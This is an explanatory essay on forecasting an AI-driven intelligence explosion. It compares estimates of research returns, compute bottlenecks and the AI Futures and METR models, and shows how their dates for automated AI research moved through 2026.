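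Most of the estimates also measure how efficiently models can be trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently models run. Tadepalli gives most weight to a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a science test fell about 3.2-fold a year (range 1.5 to 6.8). But Tadepalli counts only staff as research input. With Ho and Whitfill's faster-growing inputs, his pooled efficiency figure would give an $r$ of 0.8 instead of 1.07. A central estimate close to 1 therefore seems fair, though the true value could be well above or below 1.

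### How large and how fast

The worked example leaves out the jump in speed that full automation would bring, since a company would suddenly have far more researchers. If the jump makes software progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes two weeks instead of four months, and every total in the table shrinks to an eighth. Ten doublings then take about three months at $r=1.5$, five months at $r=1$ and almost thirteen months at $r=0.7$. So three years of progress at the old pace can fit into about one year, even when each doubling takes longer than the last. The value of $r$ matters more for what happens after that.

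*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) combines the size of this initial jump with $r$ and the distance to the limits of software. Its central value for $r$ is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into that time. These odds assume that AI has already fully automated AI research, so they don't cover when that will happen.

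The equation also treats an improvement in the quality of AIs as an increase in their number. No number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would have sped up research much, whereas a few AIs with better judgement than any human might speed it up enormously. If greater intelligence speeds up research more than greater numbers do, the true returns are higher than these estimates. Nobody has good data on how intelligence affects research output.

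### Whether experiments hold it back

On fixed hardware, experiment compute doesn't grow with the number of AI researchers. If research effort is a Cobb–Douglas mix of labour and experiment compute, as in the previous section, only the labour part rises with $A$, so an explosion requires $r$ times the labour exponent to be greater than 1. Ho and Whitfill use the companies' spending to estimate that exponent at about a third, and multiplying by a third brings every central estimate in the table below 1. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, an explosion requires $r$ to be above 1.8.

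The restriction is tighter if labour replaces experiments less easily than that. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, of 0.5, software progress could reach at most 2.2 times its original pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes a case equivalent to $\sigma\approx0.83$, in which the limit is about 30 times. That limit would eventually stop the acceleration, but an intelligence explosion could happen first.

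Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. If a company responds by using disproportionately more computing power per employee, the two must be fairly interchangeable. Each halving of the relative price was associated with about a sixfold rise in research compute per employee, which gives $\sigma=2.58$, high enough that compute would not be an obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

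In their second specification, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw computing power. They assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. They estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. Although $\sigma$ cannot be negative, the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

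The same spending can support both results. Suppose the price of computing power halves, the largest training run grows tenfold, and a company puts more of its budget into compute. If we measure compute in raw computing power, the company is switching to an input that has become cheaper, so the inputs look interchangeable. But an experiment at the scale of the largest model now costs five times as much. If we measure compute by the number of those experiments it can run, the company is spending more on an input that has become more expensive, so that input looks like something it can't do without.

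Neither estimate is very reliable. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu didn't observe research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, so the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, which undermines the second estimate in particular. But Josh You of Epoch AI, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimates that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

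A stronger reply to the bottleneck argument than the first estimate is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. Both inputs then rise with $A$, so research effort does too, and $\sigma$ drops out of the condition.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Condition if better software makes experiments cheaper | Condition if the supply of experiments stays fixed |
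| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1 | $r>1$ | $r>1$ |
| Equal to 1 | $r>1$ | $r$ × labour exponent $>1$ |
| Below 1 | $r>1$ | Ideas must get easier to find ($\beta<0$) |

The lower right-hand condition is implausible, because it would mean that a fixed human staff could set off an explosion without any help from AI. So the dispute is about how large experiments have to be. Software progress reduces the compute each test needs if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size. But if they have to test ideas at the scale of the latest model, each efficiency gain goes into a bigger model and the number of tests stays the same.

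One piece of evidence favours the pessimists. Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt older AI designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed only 2.6, or about 9% a year. If only that second part continued on fixed hardware, $r$ would be about 0.1 by Tadepalli's method, and software progress would quickly slow down. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. A company with fixed hardware and a million AI researchers would look for other methods. Nobody knows how much it would find, and we can't estimate it from past data because hardware grew throughout the period.

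Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to find out, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. The results would be more informative than another estimate based on the same few years of company data, but testing ideas at full scale costs as much as training a leading model.

### Training time

A company can't benefit from a better training method until it has trained a model with it. If each training run takes three months and each new model improves on the last by what used to be a year's progress, progress can't exceed four times the old pace, however good the researchers are.

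But better software can also shorten the runs. Suppose that during each run the researchers make training four times as efficient. The company can use a factor of two to improve the next model and the other factor of two to halve its training time. Runs then take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, which never adds up to more than six months. Each generation improves less than it would if the whole gain went into making the model better, so training time slows the explosion without preventing it. Some improvements don't need a new model, such as cheaper ways to run the existing one or better tools for it to use.

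Training runs can't keep getting shorter forever, though, because each training step starts from the result of the one before, and many experiments have to wait for earlier results. The growth equation leaves out these delays, so with enough researchers it would allow almost any amount of progress in an afternoon. As Ho and Whitfill point out, even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't perfect AI in five minutes. The equation is therefore better for predicting whether progress accelerates than how fast it can get.

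### The limits of software

No program can be infinitely efficient, so $r$ must eventually fall. Davidson and Houlden estimated that efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten, based on asking people how far it could surpass the human brain's. In a reply to readers of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson called these figures especially speculative and accepted that the range should be much wider, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

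How much the distance to the limit matters depends on how $r$ falls. Suppose $r$ starts at 1.5 and drops by an equal amount with each doubling of $A$, reaching zero at the limit. It passes 1 a third of the way there, and after that progress slows. If $\lambda$ is still 0.6 and the first doubling still takes four months, the doubling time falls only to about 2.4 months when the limit is six factors of ten away. When the limit is sixteen factors of ten away, it falls to about one month, and the fastest year brings about three and a half years of progress at the old pace. If $r$ starts at 3 instead, the doubling time falls to ten days even with the nearer limit. A software explosion could therefore begin but slow down before achieving much, or it could cover most of the distance to the limit within a few months, depending on numbers that existing data barely constrain.

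### Research that AI can't yet do

Everything so far assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do part of it, their part may slow down the rest. Suppose AI labour is unlimited for every task AI can do, and people divide their labour among the remaining tasks. If the tasks left to people make up a fraction $h$ of the total, research output can reach at most $h^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$ times what people could achieve alone, where $\sigma$ measures how easily one research task can replace another.

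| Tasks only people can do | Ceiling if no task can replace another ($\sigma=0$) | Ceiling at $\sigma=0.61$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

Tadepalli, whose model uses this formula with a central $\sigma$ of 0.61, shows that an explosion can happen without full automation, but only if $r$ is above 1 and the human share keeps shrinking fast enough to prevent the ceiling from limiting progress. Automating more tasks isn't enough by itself, because a fixed amount of AI labour then has to cover more work.

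To estimate how fast the human share shrinks, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do any task shorter than its time horizon. He took the spread of task lengths from 96 of METR's tasks, which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The ceiling would then double about 3.5 times (95% interval 0.6 to 8.2) for each doubling of research effort, more than the one doubling needed. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence.

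The 60% figure is probably too optimistic, because the last jobs left to people may be hard to automate for reasons other than how long they take. If a longer horizon doesn't help AI do those jobs, the human share stops shrinking and the ceiling doesn't rise. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the opposite possibility, that AI becomes so much better than people at choosing research directions that this sets off an explosion.

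Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could already sustain itself with people still in it. They calculate that, with $r=1$, each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent, so reaching the threshold between those models would have taken roughly a tenfold uplift. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Even if that figure is right and there was no uplift at the start, the gain is 9% per point. The true gain was smaller because labour is only one part of research.

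However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the uplift had risen from two to four during only the last four points, the gain would have been about 19% per point, above the threshold before any allowance for experiments. The calculation therefore shows that the loop wasn't self-sustaining over the whole period, but not whether it was becoming so at the end.

Amdahl's law also applies to the technology. If AI can improve only the steps that make up half the cost of training, overall efficiency can at most double, so a burst of rapid progress would stop until AI learned to improve the other steps. Even a sustained explosion in the skills needed for AI research might not carry over to skills such as managing people or treating patients, so AGI could arrive well after AI research began to accelerate sharply.

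### Software, chips and factories

In practice, hardware won't stand still while software improves. According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. More chips mean more AI researchers, so progress can continue even if $r$ is below 1. If the stock grows at a rate $g_K$, the growth rate of software settles at

$$g_A=\frac{r}{1-r}\,g_K.$$

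At $r=0.7$, software efficiency would improve about 16-fold a year. Multiplied by the growth in chips, that would raise effective compute about 50-fold a year, or 1.7 times the old pace. The new pace would stay steady as long as chip production kept growing at the same rate.

AI could also speed up chip production. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions by how much of its own supply chain AI improves.

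| Type | What AI improves | Delay before an improvement takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Algorithms and training data | Days for a change to code, weeks or months for a new model |
| AI-technology | Also the design of chips and of the machines that make them | Typically a year or more to manufacture and install a new design |
| Full-stack | Also the number of chips, through more factories and power stations | Several years for a new chip factory at today's speed |

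A software explosion could finish within months or a couple of years inside a single company. An AI-technology explosion would take several years to build up, since each round has to wait for new chips. A full-stack explosion would take even longer to build up, probably a decade or so, unless AI greatly shortened construction times. Davidson and colleagues argue that both slower types could eventually become very fast. They also argue that all three loops together could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 factors of ten before reaching physical limits, compared with 6 to 16 from software alone.

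The slower explosions are also easier to set off, because several feedback loops contribute to them. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues' model that includes the wider economy, progress sustains its own acceleration if the strengths of three loops sum to more than 1. The first is the software loop. In the second, revenue from better AI pays for training compute and data, and in the third, it pays for experiments and more AI researchers. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and each of the others 0.2, the total would be 1.1, so together they would sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. Cunningham and colleagues have no reliable estimate of the strength of the economic loops, since AI has so far had little measurable effect on total output.

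Evidence that $r$ is below 1 would therefore count against a sudden explosion inside one company, but much less against an acceleration spread over many years and industries. The slower acceleration also depends on things a software company doesn't control, such as building permits, electricity and the supply of chipmaking machines. Robots could eventually build factories faster than people do, but the first of those robots will have to be made in existing factories.

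## Two models that turn these inputs into dates

The quantities in the last three sections depend on each other, so a forecaster has to calculate them together, in short time steps, to get a date. Two models do this for AI research. The AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model in December 2025 and has revised it since. Thomas Kwa wrote a much smaller model for METR in February 2026.

Both build on an earlier model of the whole economy. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. In his simulations, that increase took about 12 years with growing human investment alone, and about five when AI also helped to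 improve software, chips and the economy. The median date for AGI was 2043, based on guesses about training compute that started from the human brain. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s once its inputs reflect how fast compute and algorithms have improved.

### The AI Futures Model, step by step

The newer model concentrates on one leading AI company. It has 33 parameters, some of them based on data and the rest on intuition.

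| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Basis for the numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute and staff | Forecasts for the leading company | Chips for training, experiments and AI coders; human staff | Projected growth, with a judged slowdown |
| Effective compute | Training compute and software efficiency | The ability of the best AI | Measured trends in ability |
| Coding | Effective compute, human coders, chips for AI coders | Total coding labour | Surveys and trials for today's uplift; judgement for the AC level |
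| Research taste | Effective compute | Average quality of research decisions | Judgement, plus data on how fast AI has passed through the human range in other skills |
| Software progress | Coding labour, experiment compute, taste | Growth in software efficiency, which feeds back into the second step | Mostly judgement |
| Milestones | Coding ability and taste | Dates for AC, SAR, TED-AI and ASI | Definitions, with a rough conversion for TED-AI and ASI |

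The compute and staff forecasts are set outside the loop, so faster AI progress doesn't produce more chips. In Kwa's approximation of these forecasts, compute doubles in 2030 and its growth then slows gradually to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, called these inputs "somewhat rough" in August 2026. Nobody had updated them since December, and he had come to expect more spending on AI.

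In the coding step, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve levels off at 105% rather than 100%, so AI reaches full automation at a finite level of ability. AI also keeps getting more efficient at tasks it can already do. The model then assigns people and AI coders to tasks in the most productive way. Different kinds of coding are poor substitutes for each other (the elasticity of substitution is about a third), so the tasks that still need people limit total coding output.

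Extra coding labour helps research only in combination with experiments. Kwa's summary, in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), gives the formula for how much experimental work the company gets done:

$$X=\left[a\,C^{0.65\rho}+(1-a)\,L^{0.5\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho\approx-0.155.$$

Here $C$ is experiment compute, $L$ is total coding labour and $a$ is a weight. The exponent of 0.5 means that a hundredfold increase in parallel coding labour has about the same effect as making the coders ten times as fast. The value of $\rho$ corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87 between coding and compute, so the speed-up from extra coding has a ceiling. The team's 90% interval for that ceiling is 2 to 201 times, which covers nearly every position in the dispute over compute bottlenecks.

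Research taste, $Q$, determines how much the company learns from each experiment. The median researcher scores 1 and the best in a thousand scores 3.7. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces each researcher whose taste it surpasses. The company's overall taste is the average across the remaining researchers and the AI that replaced the others. If human taste is lognormally distributed, as the model assumes, an AI as good as the median researcher raises this average by only 12%. An AI as good as the best researcher replaces everybody and raises it 3.4-fold.

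The last step uses the growth equation from the previous section, with research effort split into taste and experimental work:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,Q\,X\,A^{1-\beta}.$$

More efficient software, $A$, increases effective compute, which improves both coding and taste in the next step.

### Fixing the level for an Automated Coder

These equations don't determine how much effective compute an AC needs, so in the December version the team estimated it from METR's time horizons. They first simulated progress without AI help to estimate how much effective compute had grown between past models. This let them convert the trend of horizons over time into a trend of horizons against effective compute, which they then extended to the horizon they thought an AC would need.

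Kokotajlo set that horizon at three years of human work at 80% reliability, while Lifland estimated around 130 years. Both also assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take less effective compute than the last. They argue that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of any length, which means an infinite horizon, and that no finite amount of compute would get there if every doubling took the same amount.

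In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an AC. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, meaning the labour uplift of software engineers alone, and they track uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. If that quantity doubles every $D$ months, the earlier formula for time horizons gives the time to an AC as

$$T=D\,\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1},$$

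where $U_0$ is today's uplift and $U_{AC}$ the uplift an AC would provide. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The added part has to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. That takes 21 months from August 2026 and gives May 2028.

The evidence for today's uplift is thin. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported 4, which is probably too high. To estimate the doubling time, the team compared the staff's figure with an uplift of 1.25 from a survey seven months earlier. Taken literally, the two surveys imply a doubling every two months. But the newer survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gives about 3.5 months. The earlier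 survey also drew its respondents from the Anthropic staff who used the company's coding agent most. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower than the surveys suggested.

The uplift of an AC is a judgement, but an error in it changes the date less than an error in the required horizon. The full model implies an uplift of 32 in the median case, and using that instead of 20 adds only three and a half months. Raising the required horizon from 3 years to 130 adds over five doublings, which take nearly two years even if horizons double every four months.

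In the full model, today's uplift and its growth rate determine the shape of the automation curve, which in turn determines the effective compute needed to meet the definition of an AC. Uplift therefore no longer has to grow at a constant rate. Its growth speeds up near full automation because fewer tasks remain to slow down the rest.

In a third method, the AI Futures Project fits a curve to the leading AI developer's annualised revenue at each level of the ECI, and the forecasters guess how much a company with an AC would earn. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which is about a year's progress. The forecasters expect slower growth, with a median of five- to sevenfold a year, because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips serve customers.

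Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date. This is some reassurance that no single method is badly off, but the methods are less independent than they look, because all three use the same forecasts of compute and staff, and the same person chose the inputs, knowing roughly when he expected an AC. The team admits that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views. Its members tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift calculation before settling on his uplift inputs.

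### From the coder to superintelligence

Once AI does all the coding, more coding help adds little, because experiments become the bottleneck. Progress then depends mostly on research taste. A SAR arrives when AI also matches the taste of the company's best researcher. The model includes a further milestone, the Superintelligent AI Researcher, whose lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median. Extrapolating the human scale that far makes each of its experiments about 50 times as valuable as a median researcher's. Kwa has no idea whether this extrapolation is valid, and no human data could settle the question.

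Taste alone can sustain an acceleration if $m$, the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of software efficiency $A$, is greater than $\beta$. This is because the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{m-\beta}$ when coding and compute stay fixed. The condition is similar to the one for $r$ in the previous section. Each doubling of taste takes $2^{\beta/m-1}$ times as long as the one before.

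With the team's median inputs in December, $m$ was 0.248 and $\beta$ was 0.315, so each doubling took about 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling after a SAR takes six months, the 3.8 doublings needed for a Superintelligent AI Researcher take about 30 months. If each doubling instead took 30% less time than the last, as in the model behind *AI 2027*, they would take 15 months. Taste alone kept progress accelerating in 38% of the December simulations, and in 17% the acceleration was at least as strong as in the *AI 2027* model. Many of the other simulations still reached superintelligence fairly quickly because the company kept getting more chips.

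The model then estimates dates for TED-AI and ASI by converting skill at AI research into general ability. The team calls this conversion very rough, so these two dates are less reliable than the date for an AC.

The forecasters also adjust the results by hand. With Lifland's December inputs, the median date for an AC was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He shortened the next stage because the model ignores AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. According to Kwa's summary, the median simulation took five years from AC to ASI, while Lifland's own median was two years and Kokotajlo's was 1.5. These adjustments are as large as many of the disagreements over inputs.

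In August the team added the time needed to train each new AI model, which it had left out. This makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

### METR's eight-parameter model

METR's model keeps the feedback loop but drops most of the detail. It has no time horizons and no separate research taste. Kwa wanted a model that people could understand more easily and that depended less on how horizons grow. Its two equations are

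$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\left(\frac{H}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}A^{1-\beta},\qquad \ln\frac{f}{1-f}=v\,\ln\frac{CA}{E_{1/2}}.$$

$H$ is the number of human staff, $C$ is compute and $f$ is the share of AI research that AI can do. If AI does half the tasks, all the staff can work on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much. In the second equation, $f$ rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, $CA$, grows, and passes one half when $CA$ reaches $E_{1/2}$. The parameter $v$ sets how quickly improvements in AI turn into automation.

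| Input | Value or range |
| --- | --- |
| Growth in software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of AI research automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| $1/v$ | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's part of the combined exponent, $\alpha/(\alpha+\zeta)$ | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined exponent, $\alpha+\zeta$ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of finding new ideas, $\beta$ | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human staff | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
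| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slows from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa calls these inputs educated guesses and made three of the modelling choices deliberately cautious. In the model, ability gets no extra boost from accelerating growth in horizons, AI approaches full automation of research but never reaches it, and no research task can replace another, so Amdahl's law applies in full. Combining labour and compute in a Cobb–Douglas function, which has no ceiling, makes progress faster than in the AI Futures Model. Kwa thinks this makes little difference, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

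The median date for more than 99% automation of AI research is late 2032 (mid-2032 in another passage of the note). In most simulations, software by 2035 is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient as in early 2026, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high. Kwa concludes that AI could become extremely powerful in the 2030s without fully automated coding or superhuman taste. This result is useful because it doesn't depend on the least certain parts of the larger model.

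Kwa also suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. This seems too strong, since Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on its exact dates. Nobody can properly test it against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

### How much of each date comes from feedback

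Comparing each model's date with the date if recent growth held steady separates the effect of the trend from that of the feedback. The METR dates below are based on the middle of each input's range and on the assumption that growth in compute and staff slows at the end of 2029.

| Model and milestone | Recent growth held steady | Full model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's August inputs: AC | May 2028 | about December 2027 |
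| METR's model with middle values: 99% automation | September 2031 | August 2032 |

In the AI Futures Model, the rising pace brings the AC forward by about nine months. The full model requires an uplift of 32, which steady growth would reach only in September 2028, 25 months after August 2026. The rising pace cuts that wait to about 16 months. These figures are approximate because the full forecast also includes the horizon and revenue methods. Most of the wait still depends on today's uplift and how fast it has been growing.

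AI speeding up research accounts for only part of the nine months saved, because uplift also accelerates near full automation for the reason given earlier. The December version depended even more on the assumed shape of a trend. With Kokotajlo's inputs, an AC arrived in 2029 if successive doublings of the horizon got easier and in 2034 if they didn't. A steady trend with the recent four-month doubling time gave 2030. All three cases included AI help with research, so the five-year difference came from the assumed curve.

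METR's full model gives a later date than steady growth would. To reach 99% automation from the middle starting value of 37.5%, effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold. At the starting rate of thirteenfold a year, that takes until September 2031. But in the full model, ideas get harder to find, and compute and staff grow more slowly after 2029. In the middle case, software efficiency is improving less than threefold a year by mid-2032, down from fivefold at the start, even with AI's help. If that help stayed at its January 2026 level, 99% automation would arrive in the spring of 2033. The growth in AI's help saves about nine months out of more than seven years.

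The saving is so small because most of the growth in research output comes from compute. With the same middle values, output is about 850 times as high at the start of 2035 as in January 2026. More compute accounts for a factor of about 135, more staff for a factor of 2 and further automation for a factor of 3.2. Automation adds only that much because labour has an exponent of about 0.2, even though the human labour available for each remaining task has by then grown more than 200-fold through automation. METR's date therefore depends mostly on how fast compute grows, and evidence that AI is speeding up researchers changes it less than one might expect.

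The two models are also closer than their headline dates suggest, because 99% automation is a demanding milestone. Kokotajlo's threshold for an AC is a twentyfold uplift, which requires only 95% automation in METR's model. With the middle values, METR's model reaches 95% in early 2030, two and a half years before it reaches 99%. That is very close to Lifland's August forecast of January 2030, even though METR's model is deliberately cautious. The comparison is imperfect, because METR's model covers all AI research, while an AC has to do only the coding.

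The two models have little in common after the AC. METR's model can't show an intelligence explosion driven by better research judgement, because Kwa left improvements in judgement out. The AI Futures Model can show one, and its dates for TED-AI and ASI depend heavily on how quickly research judgement improves.

### Revisions up to August 2026

The December model gave much later dates than the one behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median inputs, the superhuman coder's arrival moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from weaker AI help before the milestone. The old model had ignored the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and a bug had exaggerated the help from partly capable AI. Slower forecast growth in compute and staff, the inclusion of experiment compute, and updated parameters each added about a year.

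From then on, the forecasters' dates moved earlier. The table gives their median dates for an AC after adjustments by hand.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Stated reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | None | New model with less AI help before the AC; extra time for mistakes and data shortages (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None | Horizons kept growing fast; Kokotajlo lowered the horizon an AC needs |
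| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | Uplift and revenue methods added; progress at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo) |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change in more detail. Both forecasters had assumed that horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. After METR revised its tasks and tested new models, Kokotajlo lowered this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Because of Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an AC needed from three years to one. (The April update gives Lifland's earlier median as early 2032, slightly sooner than the December post does.) In January, the median dates for TED-AI were December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland. Both moved about a year and a half earlier in the April update.

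The August medians don't show how much the forecasters' uncertainty differed. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the AC would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Halstead's 80% range was January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's was June 2027 to October 2070. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. All three used the same equations, so the gap of more than two years between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians came from their inputs and adjustments. By November, after a METR report, all three expected a SAR in 2027. Lifland and colleagues inferred from the report an acceleration that had less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's August inputs.

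## Which assumptions move the dates most

In August 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put different numbers into the same equations and got medians more than two years apart. To find which inputs matter that much, forecasters use a sensitivity analysis, in which they change an input, rerun the model and see how far the date moves. The result depends on whether the pace of progress is steady or rising. In the earlier example, the milestone is six years away at the historical pace. In the rising case, progress starts at twice that pace and doubles again each time it covers what would have taken two years at the historical pace.

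| Change | Wait at a rising pace | Wait at a constant doubled pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.26 years | 3 years |
| The milestone is twelve old-pace years away | 1.42 years | 6 years |
| The starting pace is 1.3 instead of 2 | 1.94 years | 4.6 years |
| The pace rises half as quickly, doubling every four old-pace years | 1.87 years | Does not apply |

In the earlier calculation, doubling the distance adds only two months if the pace is rising, but doubles the wait if the pace is steady. With a rising pace, the slower start adds eight months and the weaker rise adds seven, so an error about today's speed matters about as much as an error about how strongly progress feeds on itself.

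### The doubling difficulty growth factor

In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, the doubling difficulty growth factor, $d$, determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. Each doubling of the horizon takes $d$ times as many factors of ten in effective compute as the one before. If $d=0.9$ and the first doubling takes one factor of ten, the second takes 0.9 factors of ten and the third 0.81. At $d=1$ every doubling takes the same number, and above 1 each doubling takes more than the last.

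If effective compute grows steadily, the earlier formula for shortening doublings applies, with $d$ in place of 0.9. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's one-hour horizon at 80% success and assumes the first doubling takes four months. The two targets are the horizons that Kokotajlo and Lifland originally thought an Automated Coder (AC) would need.

| $d$ | Three working years (12.6 doublings) | 130 working years (18 doublings) |
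| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05 | 68 months | 112 months |
| 1 | 50 months | 72 months |
| 0.9 | 29 months | 34 months |
| 0.8 | 19 months | 20 months |

The forecasters' 40-fold disagreement about the target hardly changes the forecast date at $d=0.8$, but shifts it by almost four years at $d=1.05$. In the full model, METR found that changing $d$ alone could move the AC's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

### Why past data can't settle it

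The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, fitted two curves to the eleven time horizons available in mid-2025. In one, each doubling took about 8% less time than the last, while in the other, the rate of doubling rose gradually. Both curves had three adjustable numbers and fitted the data almost equally well. But by 2030 the first reaches an infinite horizon, while the second reaches a horizon of only a few months.

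The critique also describes six curves that someone could defend by discounting some of the data, though titotal endorses none of them. The two targets below are the 80% horizons that two forecasters chose for a superhuman coder in the first *AI 2027* model.

| Assumption | Reaches six weeks | Reaches ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| First *AI 2027* model: 10% less time, plus help from AI | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
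| The faster pace of 2024–2025 holds | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| The rate of doubling rises gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| The 2019–2025 pace holds | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

The first two rows can be ruled out because by November 2026 the best models had a horizon of about one working week, even at 50% success. The next three are harder to tell apart because they diverge only later.

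METR's chart plots models by release date, which adds another uncertainty. According to rumour, OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after finishing the first stage of its training, while the gap for xAI's Grok 3 was about a month. If companies have been releasing models sooner after training them, the abilities of the models inside those companies have grown more slowly than the chart suggests.

Kokotajlo didn't take the recent speed-up as good evidence for $d<1$. In the AI Futures Project's December post, he noted that other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to grow faster than exponentially, and that the shift to reinforcement learning might explain the speed-up. He still thought it could be the upturn expected a year or two before horizons become infinite.

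The case for $d<1$ is therefore mostly theoretical. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that planning and error-correction carry over from long tasks to longer ones. But even $d=0.9$ requires that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks take only about 60% as much progress as going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal doubts this, because training data contains far fewer worked examples of year-long jobs than of short ones.

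Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The AI Futures Project also argues that AI will eventually have an infinite horizon, but this works only if a task's length is the time people take to do it. If length is the number of steps instead, there is no reason to expect an infinite horizon. Even on the first definition, the argument doesn't show whether the curve bends upwards before the AC arrives, and that determines the forecast.

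### The other inputs, roughly ranked

Published tests of the other inputs use different models and change the inputs by different amounts, so this order is only approximate.

| Input | Change | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling time of the horizon | From 5.5 months to 4, with $d=1$ | AC in 2030 instead of 2034 |
| Required horizon | From six weeks to ten years | Up to four years, depending on the curve |
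| Growth in compute and staff | Slower forecast adopted in December 2025 | Superhuman coder about a year later |
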